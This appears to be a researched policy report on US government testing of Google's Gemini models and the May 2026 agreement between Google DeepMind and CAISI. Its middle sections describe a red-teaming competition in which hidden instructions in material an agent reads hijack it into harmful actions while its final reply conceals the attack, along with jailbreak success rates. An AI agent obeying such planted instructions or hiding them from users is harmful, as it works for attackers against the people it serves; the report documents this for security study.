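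The change plausibly helped the government reach an agreement with Google DeepMind. Lutnick removed the doubt about the institute's survival, which would have complicated any talks with Google since February. The narrower scope may have helped too. Google answers questions for a very large public, and its lawyers might well have preferred an agreement with no prospect of government tests for discrimination or limits on expression. The renegotiated OpenAI and Anthropic agreements also reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST, and Google DeepMind's agreement builds on those agreements, so the 2025 mandate probably shaped the terms that Google DeepMind accepted.

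The narrower scope looks less important given what the institute had tested. Its published work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 included nothing on discrimination or free expression, so Lutnick had mostly removed subjects that the institute wasn't visibly testing. Google had also endorsed government evaluation of cyber and biological risks under the old mandate. The contact role can't explain much either, because the institute had held it since October 2024 without an announced agreement with Google.

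The agreement with Google DeepMind came eleven months after Lutnick's announcement. This delay suggests that the old mandate was not the main obstacle, since Google would otherwise probably have signed in the summer or autumn of 2025, soon after the Action Plan came out and while its rivals were publicly praising CAISI. The delay is weaker evidence if CAISI spent most of that time rewriting its standard terms, but NIST has not said when the renegotiation took place.

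NIST gave no reason for the timing in its announcement and included no statement from Google. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said only that the new agreements would help it expand its work "at a critical moment". He did not explain why the moment was critical, but several developments may explain it. Officials had become worried about the misuse of increasingly capable models, and Anthropic was discussing the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview with the government, as MeriTalk reported. The announcement also came one day after reports that the White House was considering some form of clearance for new models before release, according to Axios. Those reports can't have started the talks, because one day is too short to negotiate an agreement, but the companies may have known earlier what the White House was considering.

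Microsoft and xAI joined on the same day as Google DeepMind. Three companies with different histories are unlikely to have finished together by chance, which suggests a shared cause in the spring of 2026, though it may only have been CAISI's decision to announce the three agreements at once. The institute's change into CAISI probably made an agreement somewhat easier for Google, mainly because the administration clearly meant to keep the new testing body, but it does not explain why Google DeepMind signed when it did.

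## What the record shows of US testing of Gemini up to April 2026

Before May 2026, neither Google nor the US government seems to have announced that a US agency had tested an unreleased Gemini model, or to have published results from such a test. The closest published work is a March 2026 research paper that gives scores for two Gemini models. Three CAISI employees co-wrote it, but a private company ran the tests, and Google had almost certainly released both models beforehand.

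### Whom Google named

Google described the outside testing of its models in several documents. Google (2025) reported in April 2025 on how it follows the G7 code of conduct. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out that November, when the model was released. The *Progress Report* (2026), which reviews Google's work on responsible AI, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) followed in February. The table also covers what Google told the press and British lawmakers about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

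| Model | Source and date | Government testers | US body among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | G7 report, April 2025 | "A government body", unnamed | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.0 | G7 report, April 2025 | "Trusted testers", not identified | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's statements, 2025 | UK institute, after release | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Safety report and model card, November 2025 | None named | No |
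| Gemini 3 | Progress report, February 2026 | UK institute, as an example | Neither named nor ruled out |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card, February 2026 | None named | No |

The government body that tested Gemini 1.5 was probably British. Google introduced that model in February 2024, and at the end of July Kelly was still looking forward to the American institute's first tests. Google had also given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK institute, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). In its G7 report, Google listed the UK institute among the organizations it works with on safety practices, but mentioned NIST for a guide to managing AI risks that Google had drawn on.

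Google disclosed more about how the outside testers worked. They designed their own methods. Some tested full-time, while others spent a day or two a week. Some probed the model by hand and described what they found, and others built automated tests that produced numerical results. The testers reported to Google's internal teams, which used the results to reduce risks and improve the company's own tests.

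The "trusted testers" of Gemini 2.0 were probably not government testers. Google used the term for selected outsiders who try a model at one stage of its gradual releases, before a small share of ordinary users get it.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune's reporters asked about the missing report and whether the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute had evaluated the model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson first replied on 2 April, saying that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations, and that a report was on its way. In that reply, the spokesperson did not say whether either institute had evaluated the model.

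There was still no report when Nolan and Kahn published their article on 9 April. They wrote that Google appeared to have broken promises it made at the White House in 2023, under the G7 code and in Seoul. Most of their criticism was about the missing report, but they also wrote that Google was "potentially in violation" of its Seoul pledge to explain what part governments play in its testing, because it had not answered a direct question about the two institutes.

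Google published a six-page model card about a week later. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted a spokesperson who called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". This reply addressed the accusations in general and left open whether either institute had tested the model. Google promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was fully available, and said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family".

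Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked results from tests in which people try to trick the model into giving dangerous answers. Bankston thought Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have a new policy of holding back results until all its users have the model. Google was calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" at the time, which could explain the delay, but it was also offering the model widely to American college students.

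The charge about the late report seems stronger than the charge about governments. The Seoul pledge sets no deadline for explaining the role of governments and does not oblige a company to answer reporters. Google also gave a partial explanation on 22 April, when it wrote about the unnamed government body in its G7 report, but that concerned Gemini 1.5, an older model. Google gave no such explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro until it said that the UK institute had received the model after release.

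If the American institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its launch, Google could easily have answered its critics by saying so. Google did not, which is some evidence that no such test took place. The evidence is weak because Google was just as unwilling to discuss the British institute, which it had worked with since 2023.

### Gemini 3 and the bodies "such as" the UK institute

Google published much more about Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety report, the company described outside tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking, manipulation, sabotage of AI research, and deception. The testers used their own methods on a similar earlier version of the model, and Google concluded from its own tests that the final version was not materially more capable. This was therefore pre-deployment testing in the ordinary sense, although nobody outside Google repeated the tests on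 the version released to the public.

Google did not name any of these testers. It called them "third party evaluator(s)" throughout, so it isn't clear how many worked on each subject. The radiological and nuclear tests are perhaps the most likely to have involved a government, because governments have expertise in that area. But private specialists do this kind of work too, and Google did not indicate that the testers were officials. The testers in that area rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for misuse as moderate, the second of four levels from minimal to catastrophic.

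In December 2025, Isaac and Larter (2025) named three private evaluators, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among those who had tested models including Gemini 3. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, their post on Google DeepMind's site, also mentioned the UK institute's tests, but not CAISI.

The most important wording on US testing is in Google's progress report of February 2026. Google wrote that for Gemini 3 it had "provided early access to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute", and used nearly the same words a few pages later about its models in general. Taken literally, "bodies such as" means that at least one other body had access, which could be CAISI, another country's institute or something else. But people also write "such as" out of habit or caution when they have only one example in mind, so the wording doesn't show whether the US government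 tested Gemini.

Later in the report, Google gave a full page to its partnership with the British government, including an automated materials laboratory and research on using Gemini in English schools. It described a memorandum of understanding with the UK institute that covers access to Google's proprietary models, joint publications and shared research. It called the partnership a "blueprint" for cooperation between companies and governments. Google mentioned no similar arrangement with Washington on that page. The last three pages cover watermarks for AI-generated images and defenses against hackers, then end with a short conclusion. They don't mention an American testing body either.

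The progress report also shows that Google's safety reports can omit governments that had early access to a model. Google's November safety report on Gemini 3 Pro named no government, but in February Google disclosed that the UK institute had received early access to Gemini 3. The absence of a US agency from the November report is therefore weak evidence that no US agency tested the model.

Google published less about outside testing for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It named no outside testers in the February 2026 model card and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail. In its own tests, the new model averaged 1.27 on a set of machine-learning research tasks, on a scale where 1 matches a human-written solution, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own setting,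 that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google did not say whether any outsider, public or private, had examined these changes before release.

### What Google's framework promises governments

Google published version 3.1 of its rules for severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April 2026, eighteen days before the agreement with CAISI. The rules are based on critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a severe risk if nothing were done about it. Two clauses give governments a role.

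In the first clause, which is about assessing risk, Google wrote that "where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments" to inform how it develops and releases models. This allows Google to consult governments but does not require it to.

The second clause is about warning the authorities, and it applies only if several conditions hold:

- Google itself has concluded that a model has reached a critical capability level.
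- The model poses a risk to overall public safety that is both material and unmitigated.
- Sharing the information would help make frontier AI safer.

Even then, Google only "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. That information may include the model's characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. Google did not say which country's authorities it would tell, or how quickly.

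Neither clause requires Google to let a government test a model before release. The second would rarely apply to a product on sale, because under the framework Google releases a model only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. It mainly covers a dangerous model that Google has not released, or one whose protections have failed. Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked" capability levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, but the clause on informing authorities does not cover them.

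Google's published findings on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro would not have triggered this clause, because Google found that neither model had reached a critical capability level. Both had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, an earlier warning that the critical level may be near. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest tasks on Google's older hacking test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 newer tasks that simulate a complete attack. A government hacking expert might well have wanted to check Google's judgment that the models were below the critical level, and the framework let Google decide whether to ask one.

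The framework does in principle allow CAISI to start testing a model before Google has finished its own tests, if Google wanted that. Google defined any release to people outside the company as an external deployment, and small private releases to particular organizations as low-risk ones. Giving CAISI access to an unreleased model would presumably count as low-risk. Google may then skip its own full assessment of dangerous abilities if its internal reviewers accept the risk.

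### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The other place to look is CAISI's own publications. CAISI published three evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and the start of May 2026, each with American models for comparison. These are the American models whose scores or names it gave:

| Chinese models | Published | American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 |
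| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 |

All of these American models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that had testing agreements.

In the first evaluation, CAISI ran seven models on 19 benchmarks. Some of these tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American frontier models in the test. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The results don't cover Gemini, although they are sometimes described as a comparison with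 American models in general.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also includes no Gemini score. CAISI found that Kimi solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges, which the AI Safety Institute had used to test o1 in 2024, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

CAISI could have included Gemini without Google's consent. The comparison models were already public, and it could have bought access to a public Gemini model. It may have left Gemini out because it knew OpenAI's and Anthropic's models better from working with the two companies, or because it thought two developers were enough for a comparison with China.

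The third evaluation is less clear-cut, because Gemini may be in it without a label. CAISI drew a chart of how the most capable public American and Chinese models had improved over time, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It borrowed a method from school exams that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

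p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points tripled the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460 ÷ 200)). CAISI concluded from the trend lines that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

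CAISI's text does not list the 35 models, but they probably included Gemini models, since it would be odd to chart the best American models over time and leave out all of Google's. If so, CAISI did test Gemini, but after release, because the chart covers only public models. CAISI published no score for Gemini by name in the text or the table of results.

### Gemini in a red-teaming competition

The only published scores for named Gemini models with CAISI's involvement come from a public agent-hijacking competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition. Over about three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making some 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeding 8,648 times.

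The organizers wrote 41 scenarios in which an AI agent was using software tools, writing code or operating a computer on someone's behalf. Each scenario worked in roughly the same way:

1. The participant saw a conversation in which a user had given the agent a harmless task.
2. The participant wrote a hidden instruction for one fixed place in the material that the agent would read.
3. The agent continued with its task, and the participant saw its response.
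4. If the participant submitted the attack for judging, a program usually checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most scenarios, a second automated judge checked whether the agent's final reply gave the attack away.

An attack usually had to pass both checks. The second exists because most users read only the final reply and will probably not look further if they see nothing wrong in it.

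Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 13 models. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against it, or roughly 1,700 times. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its reply also passed the second check, which gives the overall rate of 0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 8.5%. Participants found at least one working attack on it in every one of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results. (The organizers left out four scenarios from an opening round.)

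Much of this weakness was in computer use, where the agent works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The rate there was 16.2%, compared with 8.9% when the agent used other software tools. Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have come last without the computer-use scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

These rates are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in everyday use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The organizers also asked vendors to turn off any extra filters around their models. The contest tested the model without protections like those in Google's Chrome browser, which, according to Google's progress report, checks pages for hidden instructions while the agent is active, has a second model review the agent's actions, and asks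 the user to confirm payments.

The organizers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for most of the models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others. It is uncertain whether this helped or hurt those three. The one direct comparison, on the Chinese model Kimi K2, suggests that reasoning helps a model resist. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite having an advantage.

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and on two more, one of which was Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. Some of the attacks had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro during the contest, but that does not explain the whole gap. The researchers took at most nine successful attacks per model in each of the 41 scenarios, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on it again, so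 did about 36% of the rest, compared with at most about 19% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro was therefore clearly better at resisting these particular attacks. But its test was easier in another respect, because nobody in the contest had been targeting it. Participants would probably have succeeded more than 16% of the time if they could have studied its responses and adapted.

Neither result is pre-deployment testing. Gray Swan first held the competition in the last quarter of 2025, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro more than half a year earlier. The rerun on Gemini 3 Pro came after the competition, and there is no sign that the researchers had special access to that model.

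The contest also hardly counts as a US government test, because Gray Swan hosted it, built the benchmark and wrote the paper. CAISI and the UK institute commented on the scoring, the scenarios and the text. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the agency also contributed to the method of analysis. It reports that the models "differed sharply" in how many attacks succeeded but names none of the 13, so its readers would not learn that a Google model came last.

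Google's part in the contest is unclear. The paper lists no Google employee as an author, and it credits OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta with helping to design the scenarios. In November 2026, Reflection listed Google DeepMind as a partner in the contest, by then a recurring event, so Google may have joined for a later round.

CAISI gained some knowledge of Gemini from the competition. Gray Swan agreed to give it the full competition data, which should include the roughly 1,700 successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those attacks are probably more useful to a security agency than the published percentage, and CAISI needed no agreement with Google to get them.

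The American institute also had a small part in an earlier Gray Swan contest, led by its British counterpart. Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April 2025, four days before the contest ended, that the US institute had joined as a co-judge. That May, Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants had made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. Gray Swan kept the models anonymous during the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, describes 44 scenarios, again about attackers talking agents into breaking their rules. Even if some of the 22 were Gemini models, judging submissions for the last few days of a public contest is very different from examining one company's model before release.

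### What silence can and cannot prove

The lack of any public mention of CAISI testing an unreleased Gemini model is only weak evidence that it didn't, because CAISI probably wouldn't have published such a test. In 2025 it published detailed results for Chinese models but left OpenAI and Anthropic to describe its work on theirs. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, far more than the public has seen. Results about weapons or hacking may also be classified.

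Google's silence is more informative because Google had reasons to speak. It had asked the administration for this kind of testing in March 2025. Companies were evidently free to discuss such work, at least in part, since OpenAI publicly praised CAISI's testers that September. Google also named a government tester in the progress report but did not mention CAISI. The simplest explanation for that omission is that CAISI had not tested Gemini before release.

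The progress report mentions no American test of Gemini 3, but how strongly that suggests there was none depends on how likely Google was to mention one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a test was as likely as not before reading the report, and that Google would have mentioned it half the time. The chance of a test after reading the report is then (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = one in three. If Google would have mentioned a test nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about one in eleven. Google habitually leaves governments out of its safety reports, which suggests that the likelihood of it mentioning a test was closer to half than to nine in ten.

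This reasoning applies only to tests before release. CAISI could have tested a public Gemini model without telling Google, and the 35 unlisted models in its chart make it fairly likely that it did.

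## The May 2026 agreement between Google DeepMind and CAISI

NIST announced the agreement on 5 May 2026 in a release that also covered CAISI's agreements with Microsoft and xAI. It did not publish the text of any of the agreements, so almost all public information about Google DeepMind's terms comes from that release. Parts of the release describe the three new agreements, and other parts describe how CAISI works with developers in general. The agreement presumably covers Gemini, although NIST did not name any models in the release.

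### The announced terms

The agreement's main term is testing before release. NIST wrote that CAISI "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations" through the new agreements. Further down, it wrote more cautiously that CAISI's agreements with developers "enable" such tests. "Enable" is equally consistent with a duty to hand over every major model and an arrangement in which Google chooses what to offer. NIST did not state how long CAISI gets to test a model or how close to finished the model has to be.

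CAISI can also assess models after release. This is useful because companies keep changing their products after launch, and CAISI found the flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in the released version. Anyone can use a public Gemini model, but an agreement could also give CAISI things that ordinary customers don't get, such as internal documents or a contact who can get a flaw fixed quickly. It is unclear whether Google's agreement provides these.

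The agreements also provide for "targeted research" on measuring what frontier models can do and on making AI more secure. NIST did not name a research subject for Google. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that, under Microsoft's own agreement, the company and NIST will develop shared datasets and methods for adversarial tests, in which testers look for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse a system. That work builds on Microsoft's own tools for detecting compromised models, so it is a poor guide to what Google agreed to study.

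The agreements "support testing in classified environments", which generally means computers and premises that the government has approved for secret material. Testers there could check a model's answers against secret information about weapons, or see whether it can carry out attacks that the public doesn't know about. NIST did not say that all tests would take place in such settings, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* could easily give that impression.

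One drawback for Google is that its engineers might not see results that depend on secret information. This worry became more concrete with Trump's executive order of June 2026, which has the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers, according to a senator's letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

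Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST did not say whether this feedback goes to the companies or only to CAISI. Either way, people outside CAISI could work with an unreleased Google model, which matters to a company that worries about leaks.

NIST also wrote that the agreements leave room to respond quickly as AI advances. This is sensible, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But since the text is not public, CAISI and Google could change the terms considerably without anyone outside noticing.

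NIST wrote that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can examine dangerous abilities thoroughly. At that point, the developers known to have worked with CAISI were OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic had already described supplying unprotected versions. NIST was describing common practice rather than the terms of an agreement, so its statement doesn't show that Google must supply a reduced-safeguard Gemini or has ever done so. Nextgov/FCW went further, reporting as settled that CAISI will study such models.

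The announcement also says that CAISI's findings are meant to support "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can tell Google about a flaw in Gemini, but Google decides whether to fix it. The findings are also meant to give the government a clear view of AI abilities and of international competition in AI. CAISI had been comparing Chinese models with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and early access to Gemini would let it compare them with Google's newest models as well.

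Most of the practical questions from August 2024 remain open, including how either side can end an agreement and what kind of finding would call for action.

### Comparison with the 2024 terms

NIST wrote that the new agreements build on "previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated". Reporters understood this in two ways. Nextgov/FCW took it to mean that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had renegotiated earlier voluntary agreements. That would mean Google had an unannounced agreement with the US government before May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* instead applied "renegotiated" to the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements.

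MeriTalk's reading is almost certainly correct. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers whose testing agreements NIST had announced, and a spokesperson told Axios that those two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Google's terms therefore need comparing with two earlier sets, the original memoranda and the updated ones:

| Term | OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic, updated | Google DeepMind, May 2026 |
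|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Memorandum of understanding | Updated memorandum of understanding | "Agreement", type not stated |
| Timing of access | Before and after release | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Stated purpose | Research on AI safety, testing and ways to reduce risks | Revised to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan | National security testing and research on AI security |
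| Reduced-safeguard models | Not mentioned | Supplied in practice, at least by Anthropic; duty unknown | Duty and practice unknown |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Probably supported | Supported |
| Other agencies | Not mentioned | May take part | May take part |
| UK institute's role | Works with the US institute on feedback to the companies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Publication of results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
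| Text public? | No | No | No |

The arrangement is much the same in all three columns. A company gives the government access to its models before and after release, the two sides do research together, and the company hears what the testers found. The agreements probably have the same legal force too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original memoranda as not legally binding, and nothing NIST wrote in 2026 suggests that Google accepted a stricter form.

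The clearest change is in the stated purpose. In August 2024, NIST presented the memoranda as a contribution to AI safety and to Biden's executive order. The title of its 2026 release includes "National Security Testing," and the text never uses the word "safety." It is less clear how much this changes the tests, because the institute was already testing models on hacking and biology in 2024.

The entries on classified work and other agencies probably exaggerate the difference. Staff from the National Security Agency and three other agencies helped with the o1 tests in late 2024, although NIST had not mentioned other agencies when it announced OpenAI's memorandum. The 2026 terms may mostly put existing practice in writing. Classified testing is more likely to be new, since the published work on Sonnet and o1 gives no sign of it.

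The UK institute's disappearance from the announcement is also hard to interpret. As late as September 2025, NIST wrote that CAISI had worked with the UK institute on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and that the two bodies were still working together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* confirms that Microsoft signed with both governments on the same day in May 2026, so the UK institute had not stopped testing American models. It is not known whether CAISI may share its findings on Gemini with the UK institute, which would matter to Google because it wants governments to accept each other's tests.

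Google DeepMind already had a separate arrangement with Britain, and its text is public. The *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published by the British technology ministry (DSIT), runs for 36 months from the last signature. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and it neither helps nor hurts Google when it bids for government contracts. The American agreement is also voluntary, but neither CAISI nor Google has said how long it lasts, whether it is legally binding or how it affects government contracts. Google evidently doesn't object in principle to publishing a memorandum with a government, so the American text may be secret because CAISI prefers it that way, or because it goes into more detail about access and security.

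From public information, Google's terms appear to be close to the updated OpenAI and Anthropic terms. NIST described CAISI's agreements together and wrote that the new ones build on the old. It did not say that they are identical, and Google, which joined twenty months after its rivals, may well have negotiated over details.

### More than 40 evaluations

NIST also wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 "such evaluations", including some on state-of-the-art models that "remain unreleased", but did not name any of the models or their developers. It is unclear what the figure includes, although it is often repeated as a measure of CAISI's experience.

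NIST's previous sentence described tests under CAISI's agreements with developers, so "such" may limit the count to those tests. If so, the count excludes CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, and most of the 40 presumably concern OpenAI and Anthropic. But NIST may have used the word loosely. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google And xAI Will Let The Government Test Their AI Models*, reported the figure simply as the number of AI model evaluations CAISI had completed. An evaluation could also mean either one model or one round of tests, so CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, which covered three Chinese models, could count as three evaluations or one.

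OpenAI and Anthropic alone could account for the total. Just over twenty months passed between their memoranda and the 2026 announcement, so 40 evaluations would be about two a month, or one a month for each company. That is plausible for two companies that release models often, especially as Anthropic had CAISI test several successive versions of its safeguards. The total is therefore no evidence for or against CAISI having run a handful of tests on Gemini.

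In its remark about unreleased models, NIST used the plural "developers" and "models" in ways that leave each company's part unclear. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an obvious candidate, because the company had briefed senior officials on it and was keeping it from the general public at the time. Google could also have let CAISI test a model while the two sides were still negotiating, but nothing public supports that guess.

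CAISI had published only a small share of its evaluations when Google DeepMind signed the agreement, so Google had little reason to expect that a test of Gemini would automatically become public.

### Why May 2026

The immediate background to the agreement was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic called "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity. Anthropic did not feel comfortable releasing it publicly and gave access only to selected organizations. According to Gold, the model alarmed governments, banks and utility companies, and helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models.

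The New York Times reported on Monday, 4 May, that the White House was considering such a review and a group of experts to advise on it. CIO Dive linked the plan to pressure from national security officials. A White House spokesperson told CNN that talk of possible executive orders was "speculation", but Nextgov/FCW got confirmation of the report on Tuesday, the same day NIST made its announcement.

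Mythos gave the government a reason to want early access to every leading model. If one company's model could suddenly become much better at hacking, officials could not rely on agreements with only two developers. Google had said in August 2024 that it was in discussions with the institute, so Mythos probably did more to conclude those talks than to start them. The few weeks between the alarm over Mythos and the announcement would be very little time for three companies to negotiate from nothing. It is more plausible that they settled the last points in that time, particularly if CAISI could offer terms it had already updated with OpenAI and Anthropic.

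The possibility of a mandatory review gave companies a reason to sign. A company already working with CAISI has some influence over how testing works and can argue that a mandatory review is unnecessary. Whether Google reasoned this way is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that a mandatory review would run alongside the voluntary agreements and that nobody knew how the two would fit together. The order Trump signed in June made early access voluntary.

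Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the agreements were a form of "political insurance" for businesses that buy AI from these companies, because a supplier in favor with the Commerce Department is a safer choice. Anthropic's case shows that this protection was limited. It had worked with CAISI for longer than almost anyone, but the Pentagon still designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

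CAISI also changed directors shortly before the announcement. White House officials forced out Collin Burns after four days in the job, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, and Chris Fall replaced him. Officials other than Fall had probably done much of the negotiating, which makes it less likely that a new director's priorities explain the timing.

### What Google has said

Google said almost nothing about the agreement when it became public, which fits its general habit of saying little about government testers. Gold reported that it declined to comment further to CNN, and xAI did not respond. Microsoft published a long post the same day, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, praised CAISI's technical and national security expertise. Google could have said something similar, since in March 2025 it had asked the Trump administration for voluntary government testing.

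Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the agreement from its website. The link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The wording survives in NIST's release and in a shorter version that NIST sent out by email. There is no sign that Google DeepMind or CAISI withdrew from the agreement, but the removal left even fewer public sources for checking its terms.

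Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has since spoken several times about government testing in general. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, he called Mythos "probably a good warning shot across the bow". He welcomed the government's first moves back toward safety, including a possible order that would make testing mandatory.

Hassabis went further in July, after the government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". He proposed a standards body that would test frontier models in areas relevant to national security. Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models, and less capable models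 from startups or universities would be exempt, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Frontier companies would also face pressure to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

Testing would come in two stages. Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Gary Marcus quotes Hassabis as saying that once the body had shown that its tests worked, companies would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, was pleased with the proposal, especially its role for independent technical experts.

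Hassabis's proposal is a notable change from March 2025, when Google asked Washington only for voluntary evaluations. He was describing a policy he would like, though, rather than the agreement his company signed in May. The proposal suggests that he did not consider the existing agreements enough. They have no announced 30-day period and no test that a model has to pass.

### The argument over voluntary testing

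The main criticism is that a company can ignore CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the center has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but that neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to it. The announced terms don't let CAISI delay a release. If its testers found that a new Gemini model was dangerously good at hacking, they could tell Google and presumably other government officials, but Google could still launch on schedule.

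The government did slow some releases in June 2026, but not through CAISI. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, with little apparent effect on that decision. A government finding can therefore matter even without a formal power to delay releases, if someone powerful acts on it. Critics argue that those people may not be acting on CAISI's findings.

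CAISI also has no known duty to publish its results, so the public might never learn about a bad one, and outside researchers couldn't check CAISI's work when a model does well. Within weeks, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story covered in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume. He argued that published tests help other researchers and companies, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

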